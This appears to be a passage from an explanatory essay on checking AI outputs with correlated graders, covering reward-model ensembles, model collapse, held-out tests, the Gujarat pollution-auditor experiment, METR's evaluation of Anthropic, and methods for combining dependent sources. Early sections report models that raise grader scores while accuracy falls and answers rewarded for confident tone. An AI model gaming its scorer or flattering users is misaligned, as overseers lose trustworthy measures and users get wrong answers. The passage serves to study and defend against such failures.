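|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 60% | 54% |
| 10 | 91% | 65% | 55% |
| No limit | 100% | 67% | 56% |

Research on combining reward models fits this arithmetic. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that with *n* unbiased reward models, the expected result of training on their average approaches the best attainable at a rate of 1/√n. Averaging can't fix mistakes the models share, however, and in practice they do share some. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that combining reward models reduced but didn't eliminate *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the scorer's errors. Reward models that differed from the start of their training worked better together than those that differed only in the final stage.

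Scores can also rise while quality falls. The formula rules this out when errors are independent of quality, but training can break that assumption. If a grader tends to overrate worse responses, cov(Q, E) is negative, and the slope becomes (var(Q) + cov(Q, E)) / var(S). With var(Q) = 50, var(E) = 100 and cov(Q, E) = −60, the slope is −10/30, so quality falls by 1 point for every 3-point rise in score.

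*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that a model trained on the combined judgments of several evaluators at first became more accurate at school arithmetic. With further training, the evaluators' scores kept rising while the model's accuracy fell, as had happened with a single evaluator. Disagreement among the evaluators may not warn of this, because it doesn't reveal an error they all share (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026).

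### Models trained on model-written data

A producer can also shape its feedback by writing the material its successors learn from. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output deteriorated, losing the rare parts of the original data first. They called this *model collapse*.

Sampling alone can make successive models lose a topic. Suppose 1% of tax texts concern foreign trusts, and each new model learns only from 300 texts written by the one before. There is about a 5% chance that none of the first 300 mention foreign trusts. If some do, the share will drift up or down with each generation and most likely reach zero eventually, after which no later model can recover the topic.

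Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that this depends on throwing the old data away. When they added model-written data to the original data instead of replacing it, the error stayed bounded in a mathematical model, and the language models in their experiments avoided collapse. But Dohmatob and colleagues argued in *Strong Model Collapse*, also from 2024, that even a small share of synthetic data can keep a model from improving as its training set grows.

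Models had not collapsed wholesale by late 2026. Developers routinely use model-written data (OpenAI reports that existing models write some of its example answers), and their models have continued to improve. It is still unclear how much these methods lose or distort in ways that average scores don't show. Keeping the original data protects rare topics, but it doesn't correct a mistake that new model-written examples repeat. Filtering the examples can help if the filter is an outside check, such as running each program. If the filter is a model grader, the developer is again selecting on an imperfect score, and the next model will learn from the answers that the grader overrated.

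### Reserved measures and outside samples

The clearest warning sign is a score that rises while a *reserved measure* stays flat. A reserved measure is a test the loop never uses to train, revise or choose anything. Wen and colleagues could tell that approval had risen without a matching rise in correctness only because they had answer keys that the training never used.

The tax team could ask an outside accountant to write 400 questions and answers from current law, and keep this set away from the assistant and its graders. Suppose four successive versions of the assistant get these results.

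| Version | Graders' average score | Users' thumbs-up rate | Reserved questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 71% | 80% |
| 2 | 83 | 75% | 82% |
| 3 | 88 | 81% | 81% |
| 4 | 92 | 86% | 78% |

With 400 questions, each figure in the last column has a standard error of about 2 points, so the team can't conclude that accuracy has fallen. But the graders' scores have risen by 14 points with no sign of a matching improvement in accuracy. The thumbs-up rate doesn't show whether the answers got better, because graders and users may both be responding to a more confident tone. The team should stop using the graders' scores to guide revisions until it has rechecked the graders' error rates on version 4's mistakes.

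A reserved set of test questions becomes less reliable if the team uses it to make choices. Suppose the team tests ten versions on 400 reserved questions, and all ten are really 80% accurate, with unrelated chance errors. The best will score about 83%, and the team will think it has found an improvement. The team should look at the results rarely and write new questions once the old ones have influenced a decision.

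Fixed questions can also miss problems that appear only in live conversations, as the standard tests did for Williams and colleagues. So the team should send a random sample of live answers to someone outside the loop who doesn't know how the graders scored them or which version wrote them. The sample has to include answers that nobody flagged. If a problem affects 2% of conversations, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of missing it entirely, and a sample of 300 has a 0.2% chance. Even a sample of 300 would contain only about six affected conversations, so it makes sense to take an extra sample from the users flattery is most likely to harm, such as those who say they have already decided to claim a deduction.

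Another test needs no answer key. Yao and colleagues asked models the same question with and without a suggested answer, so that any difference came from the suggestion. The tax team could ask the assistant about one expense twice, once as a client who is sure it is deductible and once as one who is sure it isn't. It could also show a grader the same answer with and without a note from the assistant saying it has checked the figures. If the verdict changes, the team knows the source is responding to pressure, but the team still has to find out which verdict was right.

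## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

A reviewer can find an error and still not report it. For example, an accountant might stay silent because she needs the tax team to renew her contract. A known-answer test may not expose this, because if she recognises the test, she can answer honestly without risking the contract. The effect of such an incentive is hard to measure, since it requires knowing what the reviewer should have reported, but an experiment on factory inspections in India measured it.

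### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with high pollution potential. Each plant in the experiment's category chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its air and water pollution three times a year and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for false reports.

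By 2009 the auditors, the plants and the regulator all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a full audit cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. The regulator gave the reports little more than a cursory check.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. Of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

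1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings it would include.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

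Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants in the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. For particulates, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the re-measurements found 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-measurements.

Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings in the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced that share by about 80%. The table restates the estimates for 1,000 readings under each system.

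| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit when re-measured | 443 | 385 |
| Over the limit in the auditors' reports | 155 | 331 |
| Violations missing from the reports | 288 | 54 |
| Missing share of all violations | 65% | 14% |

The last row is the auditors' false pass rate, assuming they never reported a compliant reading as a violation. If they sometimes did, the true rates were higher.

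Some of the gap could have arisen even if the auditors reported honestly, because plants knew the audit dates in advance and could have run their filters only on those days. But that wouldn't easily explain why so many readings fell just below the limit, or why auditors charged less than the measurements cost. Plants in the new system also knew their audit dates, yet their gap was much smaller.

The strongest evidence that incentives caused the false reports comes from audit firms that worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. Differences between firms in training or honesty can't explain this gap. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' readings with the re-measurements, the improvement was smaller than in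 the full sample and no longer statistically significant, though this test used far fewer readings.

Plants responded to the more truthful reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, including having their electricity cut off. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The size of the average effect depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

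### Why the parts may need one another

The experiment tested the four parts only as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Pay for accuracy began a year after the other three, which gives some evidence about its effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system then rose by 0.26 standard deviations, while reports from the old system didn't change. But the timing was not random, and something else that changed that year could have caused the rise.

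One part may do little without the others. Suppose the tax team pays its accountant £10,000 a year, and passing one serious error would raise her chance of renewal from 60% to 90%. That false verdict would add £3,000 to her expected income. If the team has someone recheck a random fifth of her verdicts, the penalty for a false one would have to exceed £15,000, more than the whole contract, to outweigh that gain. If a lottery chooses next year's accountant, the false verdict earns her nothing, and a small penalty is enough to deter it. But without rechecks, she could still approve everything unread.

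Rechecking is more likely to catch repeated lying than a single lie. If an accountant passes ten errors, a 20% recheck has an 89% chance of including at least one. A single mismatch may still be an honest mistake, so the team should judge her on the pattern of mismatches. It should also pay her for agreeing with the recheck, not for the number of errors she finds, since that would give her a reason to flag correct answers.

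Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package in Gujarat cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and brought benefits of $7,300, though the estimate relies on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution. They also warn that two years may be too short to see whether the people doing the rechecks would start colluding with the auditors. In a later summary, they report that the state government officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

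### Credit ratings and the case for client payment

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower (the issuer) is to repay, and the issuer often pays for the grade. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 on the effects of this arrangement. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. A fixed difference in the agencies' methods wouldn't easily produce that pattern, although the comparison alone doesn't show which agency was right.

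Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same agency, so closeness to the sale may matter as well as who pays. Neither study assigned the payment method at random, so both are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment.

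Reforms in finance have mostly let clients keep choosing their reviewers. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront. This makes it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee after a bad rating, but the issuer can still take its next deal to another agency. When Congress was considering new audit rules in 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but the requirement did not become law.

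There are good reasons to let clients choose and pay. A financial auditor needs time to learn a company's books, and assigning auditors by lottery each year would waste much of that effort. A client may also know which specialist it needs, and may share more with someone it trusts. When clients pay, the cost falls on the party whose work needs checking, and competition keeps fees down. Reputation could also discourage false reports, because an auditor known for accuracy can charge more. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of such a premium even in Gujarat.

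The premium was not enough there, and low fees were part of the problem. But some advantages of client payment don't depend on the client choosing the reviewer. A producer could pay into a pool while somebody else sets the fee and appoints the reviewer. Appointments lasting several years would address the cost of learning the books, if the producer couldn't end them early.

### Outside evaluation of AI companies

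AI companies have begun giving outside evaluators access to internal models and records. A recent example is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

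Anthropic chooses its own evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The company looks for expertise in how evaluations can go wrong, and for independence, which rules out holding Anthropic shares or depending on the company financially or operationally. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge concerns whether a company has an evaluator, not who appoints one.

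Money is less of a concern with METR than it was in Gujarat. METR runs on donations, and according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR does need access from the company, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies in future. One team member also had a conflict of interest, having declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

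METR's access was broad but limited. Over eleven weeks, its staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

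METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer | The plant | A lottery | Anthropic |
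| Who paid | The plant | A central pool | METR's donors |
| Who could recheck the evidence | The regulator, which rarely looked closely | Engineering colleges | Nobody outside, for the redacted part |
| Who could end the work | The plant | Not the plant | Anthropic, by withdrawing access |

Anthropic said it redacted confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the material had commercial value and might help rivals speed up. The second reason has some force even for a reader who doesn't care about Anthropic's profits, because if rapid progress is the danger under assessment, publishing the methods behind it could make the danger worse.

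Because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, a situation METR itself called less than ideal. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together, so another expert could have reached a different estimate from the same material. Redactions don't always matter this much. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) went through all five redactions and judged that publishing the passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

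Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR as an organisation to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because bank supervisors have the power of a government regulator.

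METR's record partly answers the concern that the way reviewers are chosen and paid makes them lenient. METR (2026) concluded in May that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

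That second review also showed that Anthropic's public and private reports differed. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

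An evaluator that only wanted to please the company probably wouldn't have published these findings. But the objection about power remains, because METR can criticise a decision but can't stop it. The findings also don't show how often METR misses or softens a problem. The Gujarat auditors reported some violations too, and only re-measurement revealed how many they had left out.

AI evaluation could borrow that idea. A second team, bound by the same confidentiality rules, could re-examine a random part of the evidence and publish only whether it reached the same conclusions. A law could go further by having a public body assign the evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers, and stop companies from ending their access. Companies could reasonably object that few people have the right expertise and that every additional team makes a leak more likely.

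Rechecking would also be harder than in Gujarat, where the engineering colleges used the same instruments as the auditors, so a large and repeated gap was good evidence of false reporting. Two honest teams could easily disagree about how much AI is speeding up research, as members of METR's own team did. Paying evaluators to match a second team might then encourage them to guess the popular answer. It would be safer to use the recheck to find where the evidence supports more than one reading, and to pay both teams the same fee whatever they conclude.

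### Questions about a reviewer's incentives

Someone auditing a correction loop can ask these questions about each human or outside source. The answers are most useful if they were written down before the first verdict, when nobody knew whom the terms would favour.

- **Who appointed the reviewer?** Could the producer have looked for a more lenient one, and did it turn anyone down? The tax team could list three qualified accountants and draw one by lot.
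- **Who pays, and does the amount depend on the verdict?** The fee should cover the cost of doing the work properly. The answer should include future contracts, job offers and free services as well as the fee.
- **What could the reviewer see?** Who chose the sample, and which requests did the producer refuse or drop? If the tax team picks the answers for review, even an honest accountant may see only the good ones. Someone else should also be able to recheck a random part of the same material without warning.
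- **Who can edit, delay or block the report?** If the producer removed evidence, the reviewer should be free to say so, and to say which conclusions depended on it.
- **Who can dismiss the reviewer or cut off access, and on what grounds?** What happened to the last reviewer who brought bad news?

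## Weighing dependent sources and choosing which to add

When two honest reviewers approve the same answer, the second approval usually adds some support for it, even if both relied on the same evidence. The team needs to know how much before it decides how far to trust the answer or whether to pay for another reviewer.

### What a second report is worth

In Pilditch and colleagues' storm example, a listener starts out 50% sure that there will be a storm tomorrow. Weather forecasts are right 80% of the time, but the listener hears only what two friends, Alex and Jessie, say. The published figures follow if each friend also passes on a forecast correctly 80% of the time.

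Alex predicts a storm. If a storm is coming, he predicts one when the forecast is right and he repeats it correctly (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), or when the forecast is wrong and he garbles it (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so the total probability is 0.68. If no storm is coming, the probability that he predicts one is 0.32. The listener's belief that a storm is coming therefore rises from 50% to 68%.

Then Jessie predicts a storm too.

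- **Separate forecasts.** Both friends predict a storm with probability 0.68² = 0.4624 if one is coming and 0.32² = 0.1024 if not. Belief rises to 0.4624 / 0.5648 = 82%.
- **The same forecast.** If a storm is coming, both predict it with probability 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.52. If not, the probability is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Belief rises to 0.52 / 0.68 = 76%.

The gap widens as more friends say the same thing.

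| Friends predicting a storm | Separate forecasts | Same forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 82% | 76% |
| 3 | 91% | 79% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% |

Jessie's report is useful even when she heard the same forecast, because it makes the listener 94% sure of what the forecast said. But however many friends repeat the forecast, the listener can't be surer of the storm than if they had heard the forecast directly. Similarly, three graders with the same answer sheet can show the team very reliably what the sheet implies, but the team can't be surer that an answer is right than the sheet's accuracy allows.

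Pilditch and colleagues use calculations like this to challenge a rule of thumb from the study of argument. The rule gives independent testimony the strength of the strongest witness and linked testimony the strength of the weakest. Here it would leave the listener at 68% in both cases, which is too low.

### When repeating one instrument confirms more

The storm example fits the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, which says that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a claim more strongly than uniform evidence. The thesis can fail when nobody knows how reliable the sources are. *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes, 2020) compares the models philosophers have used to look for such exceptions.

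Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found exceptions in a model where a reliable instrument is always right and an unreliable one answers at random. Suppose an instrument has a 10% chance of being reliable, an unreliable one answers "yes" 20% of the time whether or not the claim is true, and the claim starts with a probability of 50%. François Claveau objected that broken instruments more often give the same answer every time. In his version, a fifth of the unreliable instruments always answer "yes" and the rest always answer "no". The table shows how probable the claim becomes in each model.

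| Unreliable instruments | After one "yes" | After a second "yes" from the same instrument | After a second "yes" from another instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at random | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| Are stuck on one answer | 61% | 61% | 71% |

In the first row, a second "yes" from the same instrument is stronger evidence than a "yes" from another instrument, because an instrument that answers at random would rarely give "yes" twice. The repeat raises the chance that the instrument is reliable from 22% to 58%, and a reliable instrument is always right. With two instruments, the chance that each one is reliable reaches only 25%. In the second row, a stuck instrument would certainly give the same answer again, so the repeat adds no information.

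If *ρ* is the chance that an instrument is reliable and *a* is how often an unreliable one says "yes" at random, repeating one instrument confirms more when

2a + ρ/(1 − ρ) < 1.

This can happen only if the instrument is probably unreliable and an unreliable one gives a "yes" result less than half the time. At ρ = 50%, two instruments are always better.

Barbara Osimani and Landes found exceptions in a third model, where reliable sources make occasional mistakes and unreliable ones lean towards "yes", as a sponsored study might. Claveau also described cases in which making two sources slightly more independent weakened their joint support. Landes traces these cases to inconsistencies in Claveau's measure of partial independence. These cases disappear under a simpler measure, though Bovens and Hartmann's exceptions remain.

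A model grader is usually more like the stuck instrument. A grader that has learned a false tax rule will probably apply it each time, so asking again gives little evidence about whether the rule is correct. The advantage of repetition also comes entirely from learning whether the instrument works, and a test with known answers shows that more directly. The exceptions therefore matter mainly for sources that nobody can test.

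### When a go-between has combined the reports

The storm calculation requires the listener to hear from Alex and Jessie separately. Suppose the listener hears only from Danny, who has talked to both. Pilditch and colleagues assume that Danny predicts a storm 70% of the time if both friends did, 30% if neither did and 50% if they disagreed. If Danny predicts a storm, the listener's belief that one is coming then rises from 50% to 57%, whether or not the friends heard the same forecast.

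The two cases match partly because Danny follows the same percentages in both, which is the reason Pilditch and colleagues give. They also match because, in this example, each friend who predicts a storm raises Danny's chance of predicting one by 20 points, so agreement between the friends gets no special weight. If Danny instead predicted a storm only when both friends did, his prediction would put the chance of a storm at 82% with separate forecasts and 76% with a shared one, the same as if the listener had heard both friends predict it.

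A deeper problem remains whatever those percentages are. A *Bayesian network*, which is a diagram of variables with a table of probabilities for each, can calculate what follows from Danny's table, but somebody has to fill it in first. That requires knowing how Danny actually combines what he hears, and he may not know that his friends shared a forecast. A table based on how he ought to combine the reports would describe an ideal Danny, not the one the listener heard from. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which appear as soon as people talk back to one another.

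The tax team has this problem whenever a manager reports that "the reviewers are happy with the answer". No formula can recover the number of separate checks from that sentence, so the team should ask for each reviewer's verdict and what it was based on. Pilditch and colleagues similarly suggest that detail helps. Someone who hears from three neighbours that John saw a bear on Tuesday at 10pm can tell that there was one sighting, whereas three reports that "someone saw a bear" could describe three sightings.

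### Choosing a source of numerical estimates

For scores and other numerical estimates, the choice between adding a similar source and adding a different one depends on variance. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) calculate the variance of a panel's average by dividing a single grader's error variance by the effective number of sources.

Suppose the team has one source with variance 1. Adding an equally accurate source that has a correlation of 0.8 with the first raises the effective number of sources to only 1.11, so the variance falls to 0.9. Adding an independent source with twice the variance instead lowers it to 0.67 if the team weights each source by the inverse of its variance. The first source then gets two thirds of the weight, and the combined variance is (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 2 = 0.67. Even a plain average would lower the variance to 0.75.

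An equally accurate source with correlation *r* is worth the same as an independent source whose variance is (1 + r)/(1 − r).

| Correlation of the similar source | Variance after adding it | Variance of an equally useful independent source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 9 |

Suppose a second source has the same variance as the first and a correlation of 0.8 with it. An independent source with nine times the variance would help just as much, provided the team gives it only a tenth of the total weight. A plain average of the first source and this noisier one would have 2.5 times the variance of the first source alone.

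A noisier source whose errors correlate with a better source's may add nothing. It deserves no weight when the correlation equals the better source's standard deviation divided by the noisier one's, as with a source that has twice the standard deviation and a correlation of 0.5. Above that point, the formula gives the noisier source a negative weight, which in theory cancels some of the better source's error, but a team would need to know the correlation very precisely before relying on that.

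These calculations assume ordinary noise around the truth. A plain average is vulnerable to a source that fails completely, such as a grader whose unreadable reply the software records as 0. Acharya and colleagues found that such failures affected 0.6% of scores on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where they affected a third of the smallest grader's scores. They recommend the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the graders' scores. When graders rate several qualities at once, it can discount an odd combination of ratings even if each rating looks plausible alone. In their tests, the geometric median did much better than the average when they inserted failures biased in one direction, but the average did better with ordinary noise. With three graders, the geometric median can withstand one failure but not two.

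### A fourth grader or more accountant time

The tax team has money for either a fourth grader or a few more hours of an accountant's time. At the correlation the team has measured, 0.5, a fourth grader would raise the panel's effective number of sources from 1.5 to 1.6. But unlike the accountant, a grader can read every answer, so the team should compare how many of the remaining errors each would catch.

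Suppose the three graders pass 860 answers a week and 40 of those are wrong. The fourth grader catches half of all wrong answers in a known-answer test, but only 10% of those the other three miss. It also flags 5% of right answers. For the same price, an accountant could check 100 of the passed answers, catching 80% of the wrong ones and flagging 2% of the right ones.

| Option | Answers checked | Wrong answers caught | Right answers flagged |
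|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth grader | 860 | 4 | 41 |
| Accountant, random answers | 100 | 4 | 2 |
| Accountant, topics on which the graders have failed together | 100 | 12 | 2 |

The last row assumes that 15 of the 40 errors fall within the 100 answers on those topics. The accountant's time is the better purchase, mainly because the team can direct it at the graders' shared weaknesses. The accountant can also trace an error to the answer sheet, which another grader would assume is correct.

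This works only if she checks the answers against current law instead of the printed guide, and doesn't see the graders' verdicts first. The team should also reserve some of her hours for checking randomly chosen answers, since errors may be growing on topics nobody has thought to target.

The decision would change if a fourth grader caught 30% of the errors the other three miss, which would match the accountant's 12. The team can easily check this by testing any candidate on the planted errors that all three graders missed.

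### Majority votes, weights and shared errors

A majority vote combines yes-or-no verdicts by giving every source the same weight. The best rule gives a source with accuracy *p* a weight of log(p/(1 − p)) if the sources err independently, each is as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones, and right and wrong answers are equally common.

If three graders have accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, their weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The first outvotes the other two combined, so the weighted vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 86.8% for a simple majority. If the two weaker graders were each 80% accurate, they could together outvote the first, and the weighted vote would be right 92.8% of the time.

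Even a modest correlation between the two weaker graders' errors can erase that advantage. Above about 0.22, the majority is less accurate than the 90% grader alone, even if that grader's errors are independent of theirs. Accuracy weights would not prevent this, because they don't account for the correlation.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* presents two rules that account for shared errors. Both use a model from physics that gives each pair of graders a number for how strongly their verdicts vary together. In the simpler version, these numbers are the same whichever label is true, and the rule is a weighted vote that discounts repetition. In the fuller version, the numbers can depend on the true label, so the pattern of agreement among graders is also evidence of which label is true.

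When graders are dependent, a pass from both can be evidence that an answer is wrong. In an invented example, two graders each pass 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. They usually disagree on right answers, and both pass only 20% of them. They always agree on wrong answers, so both pass 40% of them. If right and wrong answers are equally common, an answer that both graders pass has a 33% chance of being right. Treating the graders as independent would put that chance at 69%.

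The paper tested the rules with ten graders on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is accurate. The rules estimated their weights from the verdicts alone, without an answer key.

| Task | Majority vote | Weights assuming independence | Simpler dependence-aware rule | Fuller dependence-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
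| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The better dependence-aware rule beat the independence-based weights by 7 to 10 points on each task. But the comparison leaves out the best single grader, so it doesn't show whether the team should have used a panel.

Kohli included that comparison and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Two standard methods, Dawid–Skene and weighting graders by accuracy, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the nine graders lost to shared errors, even though the second method used the answer key.

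| Task | Majority vote | Better of the two standard methods | Best single grader | Independent graders (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better model answer | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

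On the last three tasks, switching to the best single grader recovered between a third and nearly half of the lost accuracy. On the first task, six of the nine possible grader removals made the panel more accurate, and dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro alone added 1.3 points.

Kohli also tried weights based on the correlations between errors. These recovered 20.6% of the lost accuracy on one task but did worse than a simple majority on another. Kohli argues that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from a panel equivalent to about two. That claim goes further than the results, since the invented example shows that a pattern of agreement can carry information that a count of effective votes leaves out. The two studies used different graders and tasks, and Kohli did not test the rules based on the physics model. Those rules' gains of 7 to 10 points are encouraging, but the rules need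 a test that includes the best single grader.

The tax team should rely on its best source alone when it has enough labelled answers to identify that source, the others are clearly less accurate, and the others tend to err together. It should choose the source using half of the labelled answers and compare it with the panel on the other half, because the top scorer among several is often partly lucky. The best source may also differ by topic. One grader could decide arithmetic questions and another legal questions, while the remaining graders flag answers for a person to recheck but do not vote.

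If several sources are about equally accurate, a majority vote is a sensible default. A dependence-aware rule is worth trying when the team has at least a thousand or so verdicts to fit it and a labelled sample to check the result. With ten graders, the fuller version of this rule requires estimating 90 pairwise numbers, 45 for each true label, and a small batch doesn't contain enough data for that.

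### Whether separate work produces independence

Rules for combining sources are of limited help when the sources share errors, so engineers have tried to build sources that don't. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system follows the majority of their outputs. Some safety systems, such as the one for the Airbus A310's slats and flaps, instead use two programs and disconnect the system if their outputs differ too much. Neither arrangement protects against a mistake that the programs share.

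Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the experiment that Ron and colleagues later repeated with AI agents. The experiment tested whether programs written separately also fail independently. Each of the 27 student programs had to pass 200 tests to enter. In a million further tests, six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed less than 1% of the time.

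Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The paper's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. The distance between the two universities, one in Virginia and the other in California, did not prevent shared faults. Every shared fault the researchers found in their first analysis involved programs from both.

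Some of the shared faults were mathematical errors. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by measuring the angle between them, and forgot that it could be 0° as well as 180°. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the shared mistakes.

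Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may leave shared faults behind. It catches mistakes peculiar to one programmer, but testers are likely to share the misconceptions common among programmers and so miss the faults they cause. A team that selects graders with a known-answer test could face the same problem, because the errors that remain in the graders that pass may mostly be ones the test's author also overlooked.

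### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students rejected the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote them as calling the programming process casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

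Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. This happened often in their experiment. The UCLA group had not published the failure rates needed for a statistical test. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Knight and Leveson's specification described what the program should do without prescribing a method.

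The best evidence against the critics came from *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), a NASA-led study of 20 programs. Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, were among its authors. According to Knight and Leveson, the study used a development method close to UCLA's and also found that failures were not independent. The critics may still be right that better methods reduce shared faults, but nobody had compared methods on the same problem.

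Knight and Leveson's original claim was also narrower than the argument around it. They rejected the assumption of independent failures for one small program, said that the result might not extend to others, and did not say that voting was useless. In their data, a single program failed about 700 times per million tests on average, and a majority of three failed about 40 times. If failures had been independent, the majority would have failed about once. Voting therefore helped a great deal, but an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the system's reliability about 40-fold.

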